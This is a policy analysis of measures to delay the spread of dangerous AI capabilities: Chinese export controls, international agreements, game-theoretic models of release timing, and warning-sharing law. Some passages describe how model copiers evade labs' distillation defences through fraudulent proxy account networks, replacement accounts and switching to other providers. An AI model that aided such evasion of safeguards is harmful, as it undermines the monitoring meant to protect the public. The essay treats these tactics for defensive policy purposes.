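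Just Security proposes letting Chinese models into the American market if they pass the same safety tests as American ones. This would be fairer than a ban based on nationality, and it has a precedent in China, where developers must submit models for review before offering them to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had gone through that process by the end of 2025. A developer that cares about American customers would have a reason to cooperate, but one that fails the tests could give up the American market and publish its model anyway. Developers can easily give up one market while serving others, as Meta did when it withheld licences for some of its Llama models from companies based in the EU.

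Testing a model is still useful when a government can't stop its release. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 although they had no power over Moonshot. If a test found that a model had a new ability to attack, say, a common type of industrial controller, officials could warn its owners before the weights came out. They would need more time than the few days they had with Kimi K3.

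### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government can block Moonshot or Z.ai from releasing a model, and it has started to consider when it might do so. In early July, the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after news of the meeting emerged, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and called for laws and warning systems to keep AI secure.

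On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would completely prohibit some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Other technologies would need an export licence. The ministry gave misuse as one reason, mentioning AI that writes malicious code to attack infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

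The draft treats hosted access in the opposite way from the American order of June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers placing a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad, but not letting foreigners use one through an API. This distinction makes sense for safety, because a developer can monitor an API and close an account. It also suits China commercially, since its companies could keep selling access to foreigners without handing over the model.

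Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The exemption would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot might need permission before publishing a successor that contains listed technology. The simpler process could be a form that officials always approve. It could also become the first national system to require a licence for publishing certain weights.

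Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but companies have already had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Registration has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing strong models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, though the requirement may not have applied to that model.

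If Beijing held back its companies' best models, the models available to everyone else would probably fall further behind the closed leaders. At release, Amazon's Ergo trailed those leaders by nearly four months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. But two releases are too few to support a confident forecast, and American companies might publish stronger models in response. A longer lag would give defenders more time against criminals. The Chinese government and its hackers would still have the withheld models, so the controls would not reduce the danger that worries Amodei most.

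Chinese export controls on model weights would also harm many honest users abroad. Singapore's national model builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as does K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates. Those countries could keep the versions they have but might not get later ones. A government that had switched to Chinese weights to avoid American export controls would face Chinese controls instead.

### The Paris Call and the UN's request

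International steps so far have been much more modest than the global testing Amodei wants. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

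The Paris Call does not include China, which has authority over the leading open-weight developers, or the United States, which has authority over most of the leading closed labs, so it places no obligation on either government. The incident alerts could still help, because a country that learns of an attack with a newly released model can warn its own hospitals and utilities even if the developer's government has not signed.

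Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN includes both China and the United States, but its Secretary-General can't require either to accept inspections or delay a release. A year would be fast for a treaty, but if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, people will be able to download models that hack as well as today's best closed ones well before the year is over.

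## What happens when one group acts and the others do not?

Most measures against diffusion cover only some of the possible sources of a dangerous capability. California's law doesn't bind a developer beyond the reach of American courts, Anthropic's defences don't protect Google's models, and no chip rule stops an American company from publishing weights. The time a partial measure gains therefore depends on the developers it leaves out.

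### The earliest release decides

Economists often treat the amount of a public good, such as clean air, as the sum of what everyone contributes, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. One of Hirshleifer's examples is an island where each citizen builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, and the sea comes in where the wall is lowest. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

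Delaying the spread of a capability is close to a weakest-link good. Nobody can roll back all the copies of published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, so the delay ends when the earliest source lets the capability out. If source *i* would release it after *tᵢ* months, then

delay = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *tₙ*).

Suppose three developers would publish after 4, 9 and 12 months. Persuading the quickest to wait a year delays the first release by only five months, because another developer publishes at month 9. Persuading the slowest to wait two years does not delay it at all.

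The match isn't exact, because a thief may keep stolen weights private, and a later release can still add danger if the model is cheaper to run. Finding software flaws is closer to a best-shot good, since one researcher's discovery is enough to start work on a patch. A few labs with early access can therefore do much more for defence on their own than a few cautious developers can do for prevention.

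Nobody knows release dates in advance, so a more realistic calculation uses probabilities. Suppose a capability could get out through an American open-weight developer, a Chinese one, or a leak from a closed lab. The American developer's release rate is 0.10 per month, which means that if it were the only source, the capability would get out after ten months on average. The Chinese developer and the leak each have a rate of 0.05. With constant rates and independent sources,

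expected delay = 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 5 months.

These rates are invented, but they show how the sources interact.

| Change | Combined monthly rate | Expected delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 5 months |
| The Chinese developer halves its rate | 0.175 | 5.7 months |
| The American developer halves its rate | 0.15 | 6.7 months |
| All three sources halve their rates | 0.10 | 10 months |
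| The American developer never publishes | 0.10 | 10 months |

If only the American developer halves its rate, the expected delay grows by 1.7 months. If the Chinese developer and the closed lab have already halved theirs, the same step adds 3.3 months. Restraint by one group therefore adds more delay when the others also hold back, which is a good reason for developers to make their promises conditional on one another. It also means that the expected delay can't exceed ten months if only the most likely source holds back, even permanently.

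Theory offers some hope for joint restraint. Whoever contributes least to a weakest-link good lowers the total for everyone, themselves included, so people should be less tempted to leave the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported experiments that strongly confirmed this. But group size matters. In experiments that John Van Huyck and colleagues published in 1990, most pairs of players settled on the choice that was best for both, while groups of 14 to 16 soon fell to the lowest choice. AI developers also compete for customers, and the first to publish may win them. A state that wants a capability for its own hackers sees no value in delaying its release.

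### Ten well-meaning developers

Developers can fail to hold back even if all of them want to avoid harm. Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published. Each runs its own tests and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

When each member of a group can act alone on its own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, because the decision in effect falls to whoever most underestimates the harm. This happens even if every member is purely altruistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call it the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

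Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member give weight to what the others think. If a developer in the example could publish only when at least one of the other nine also judged its model safe, the chance of a harmful release would drop from 65% to 26%. Requiring six of the ten to agree would cut it to under 0.02%, but would also block good releases. If publication were beneficial and each developer had a 60% chance of recognising that, a six-vote rule would stop it 37% of the time, while a two-vote rule would almost never stop it. Asking for a second opinion therefore provides much of the benefit of a vote while rarely blocking a good release.

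*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The objection is fair here, because a closed lab can profit from persuading rivals not to publish. Some releases that a majority would have opposed may also turn out to be useful, as GLM-5.2 was to Hugging Face after its break-in. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't automatically apply to every agent. A developer that knows it could be the one making the mistake can require stronger evidence before publishing. If that reduced each developer's chance of a mistake to 2%, the chance of a harmful release would be 18%.

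Commercial developers have weaker reasons to be careful than the altruists in this example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could cause a disaster and a public reaction that devastates the whole industry, while its competitors would bear most of the losses. Each company therefore takes too little care. The paper concludes that a mandate might raise the companies' profits as well as public welfare.

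### Where the sources are not independent

Both calculations assume that the sources are independent. In practice, developers read the same research and use the same benchmarks, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The 65% chance of a harmful release would fall to 10% if all ten developers always reached the same conclusion, because they would all publish or none would. It would rise to 100% if no two of them ever made the mistake at the same time.

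A single event can also raise every developer's rate at once. DeepSeek's paper on R1 did this by giving other teams a working recipe for training models to reason. Restricting advanced chips could likewise lower many developers' rates at once, because nearly every developer of large models needs them. If a chip rule halved the release rates of both open-weight developers in the example but didn't affect the chance of a leak, the expected delay would rise from five months to eight. Neither developer could achieve that long a delay by halving only its own rate.

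One party's action can also change another's incentives. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that comments by David Sacks suggested labs' defences against copying could make government intervention less urgent. If officials relax for that reason, they will be ignoring the arithmetic above, in which slowing one source gains more time once the others have slowed. In February, Anthropic described the reverse problem, arguing that Chinese developers had used distillation to undermine American chip controls and that observers had mistaken the resulting progress for proof that the controls didn't work.

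Blocking one source can also raise another's rate. In the example, if the American developer halved its rate and this raised the other two sources' monthly rates by 0.025 each, the combined rate would return to its original 0.20.

### Where copiers and users go instead

When Anthropic announced its new defences in October, it urged other American labs and cloud companies to adopt similar ones. Zhou reports that Anthropic argued that patchy protection would move distillation to less protected services. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic also admitted that labs have a financial reason to do nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. A lab that leaves its models unprotected could also gain the customers that Anthropic turns away.

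Reuters reported in late November that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work, citing a person familiar with the company (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The person said Moonshot had therefore started distilling Google's and Meta's models, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters. If the account is accurate, the safeguards slowed Moonshot somewhat and shifted some of its distillation to other companies' models. Moonshot would lose less by switching the closer Google's and Meta's models are to the best available.

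Distillers could also turn to models they can download. A developer that runs another company's open-weight model on its own machines can collect as many answers as it likes, with the full reasoning, without anyone seeing. These models are months behind the best closed ones, so distilling from them gives weaker results. But their availability limits what closed labs can achieve by protecting their APIs.

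In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects that when governments or companies restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where oversight is minimal. Many countries have few alternatives of their own. Gomes cites research that found cloud data centres open to the public in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip used for AI.

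Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions but not how many do. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to run models but a small fraction of the 32,000 or more needed to train a frontier model in three months. Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that employees ignore company rules, but the 69% includes leaders who only suspected it, and how employees behave reveals little about how criminals would.

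Whether displacement makes a restriction counterproductive depends on how well somebody was watching before. Suppose a service catches a share *c* of the people who try to misuse it. The service then shuts all of them out, and a share *d* moves somewhere nobody watches, while the rest give up. Misuse increases only if

*d* > 1 − *c*.

If the service catches half of its misusers, more than half must move elsewhere before the restriction does harm, but if it catches 90%, the threshold drops to 10%. Gomes's argument is strongest against driving people away from well-monitored services, as the June order on Fable 5 may have done. It is weak against withholding weights, because nobody monitors a model that people run on their own machines.

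Gomes would keep weights widely available and put the controls in chips that can prove what they are running. Gomes acknowledges difficulties with older chips, the number of machines and civil liberties. Until such chips are common, it would be more practical for governments to combine restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, an option Gomes also describes. Honest users could then use those services, so people determined to evade supervision would make up a larger share of those who left.

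Zhou describes a section of the US Senate's proposed defence bill that would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers. To prevent evasion, the ban would also cover models that other companies substantially derive from them through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. This extension would be difficult to enforce because methods for tracing a model's ancestry still work poorly on merged models.

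### The delays of November 2026

In the last week of November, Reuters and The Information reported that Chinese models had been delayed, which is the nearest thing to a test of these measures. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late, and according to Constantin, Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027 if the company lost all its overseas computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre.

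The News International also reports an internal estimate from October, in which DeepSeek researchers thought their lag behind the best American models could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. On that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek between three and six months. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the benefit from inside a Chinese developer, but The News International gives no source for the figure. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months, but this may be the same estimate.

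The figure is probably too high as a forecast, because nobody has cut off distillation completely. Anthropic's 90 to 99% reduction applies only to its own models, and Moonshot has reportedly found others to copy. The figure is also an estimate for one developer, whereas the public gets a capability from whichever developer publishes first. If every Chinese developer fell nine months behind, American releases like Amazon's Ergo, which came out nearly six months behind the leaders, could still keep the public's lag to about six months. More American releases may follow. The start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model in October with money from Nvidia. The American government can regulate these developers more easily than it can regulate Moonshot.

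Nearly everything known about the delays comes from anonymous sources, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) points out that all the claims about the new schedules come from insiders. They may know a great deal, but a developer that is behind schedule has a reason to blame American restrictions rather than its own engineering. A model with 3 trillion parameters is hard to train under any conditions, and nobody knows whether GLM-5.5 would have been ready on time without the restrictions.

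The two measures are also hard to separate, since The Information describes the government and American labs clamping down at the same time, though the dates help a little. The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, with a grace period until February, so it is unlikely to explain why a model due in November was already late, unless suppliers had started cancelling contracts in advance. Labs had been tightening their defences since at least the end of August, which is a more plausible cause of the delay so far. The forecasts for 2027 depend mostly on the chip rule.

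Comparing Moonshot and Z.ai over the coming months could help separate the effects of the chip rule from those of the distillation defences. Moonshot trains on computing power rented abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. If Moonshot slows down much more than Z.ai, the chip rule is probably the main cause. If both slow down about equally, the distillation defences look more important. With only two companies to compare, a good or bad engineering decision could also produce either result.

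Moonshot and Z.ai are both adapting. Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.4 suggests that having fewer chips won't reduce its models' abilities proportionally. Acting on chips and distillation together has probably delayed Chinese developers somewhat, but the evidence doesn't yet show the longer lag in hacking or biology that defenders need.

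### Who tells whom

A lab that bans someone for copying its model protects only itself unless it warns the company that the copier will try next. It often needs information from others to recognise the copier. Anthropic found that proxy services spread their accounts across its API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. In some cases Anthropic worked out who was behind a campaign partly because other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. In February it said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

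In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all members, yet Moonshot could reportedly switch from copying two of them to copying the other two. A member that receives a warning doesn't have to strengthen its defences. Hugging Face and the Chinese developers were not members, so the agreement did not cover the main route by which open-weight models reach the public.

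Governments have mostly encouraged voluntary reporting. In January 2025 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a guide to how companies can share information about attacks on AI systems. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for a centre to pass such information to operators of critical infrastructure. The British and American testing institutes also publish some of their results.

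| Discovery | Who usually notices first | Existing channel | Who may hear nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An account copying a model | The lab | Voluntary sharing with labs, clouds and officials | Small labs and foreign resellers |
| A customer preparing an attack | The lab or host | Police | Hosts of open-weight models, where the customer may go next |
| Stolen weights | The lab | Incident reports to some regulators | Sharing sites and cloud companies |
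| A dangerous ability in a published model | A testing institute or outside researcher | Public reports | Small organisations that need to patch |

### What the law lets companies share

Competition law allows companies to warn each other about attacks but makes it risky for them to agree on what to sell. In 2014 the American competition authorities said properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among labs to delay their releases, or to refuse the same customers, is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Even the two-vote rule that would reduce harmful releases could look like a pact between rivals to limit supply. A government can remove most of this legal risk by passing an exemption or giving the second opinion itself.

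The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies from antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they shared signs of a cyber threat, provided they first removed personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer's terms of service. Using stolen payment cards to copy a model probably counts as a threat, but legitimately paying for access and then training another model on the answers may not. The Act also lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it temporarily, so companies can't rely on it for a permanent system.

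Privacy law can limit what labs share, because the most convincing evidence often identifies people. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. European data protection law treats network security and fraud prevention as legitimate reasons to use personal data, but only as far as necessary. A lab could probably share a suspicious network address on that basis, but would have more trouble justifying sharing a customer's whole conversation history.

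In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally lets a service it covers share customers' account records, but not the contents of their messages, with another company. The service usually can't volunteer the same records to the government unless it is protecting its own rights or property, or believes there is an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. Whether the Act covers AI services is unsettled. If it does, a lab could more easily report someone who stole its service, or who seemed about to poison a water supply, than someone planning to extort a shop. Investigators could still demand the records through legal process.

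### Warnings nobody has to send

The law seldom requires a warning, even where it permits one. California's law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a lab could lose a model to a foreign intelligence service without having to report it under that provision. Companies that have signed the European code of practice must report such a theft to the EU's AI Office within five days. But the code doesn't require the AI Office to alert the sharing sites and cloud companies that might find the stolen file on their servers. Those sites and companies would also need a way to recognise the file, but a lab won't hand out its weights for comparison, and a simple digital fingerprint stops matching once the thief changes the file.

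A customer whom a closed lab bans for preparing an attack can move to a host of open-weight models. The lab may not know which host the customer will choose, and if the customer is innocent, warning every host could shut them out of AI services altogether. Banks face a similar difficulty with shared fraud lists. A workable system for sharing warnings would need a standard of evidence, a time limit on each entry and a way to appeal, but no organisation has the job of running one.

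Once a dangerous model is public, the people who most need a warning are also the hardest to reach. AISI reported on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability about a month after Moonshot published the weights. A large bank has staff who read such reports, but a small water company probably doesn't. No law appears to have required Moonshot, AISI or the sites hosting the weights to warn the water company.
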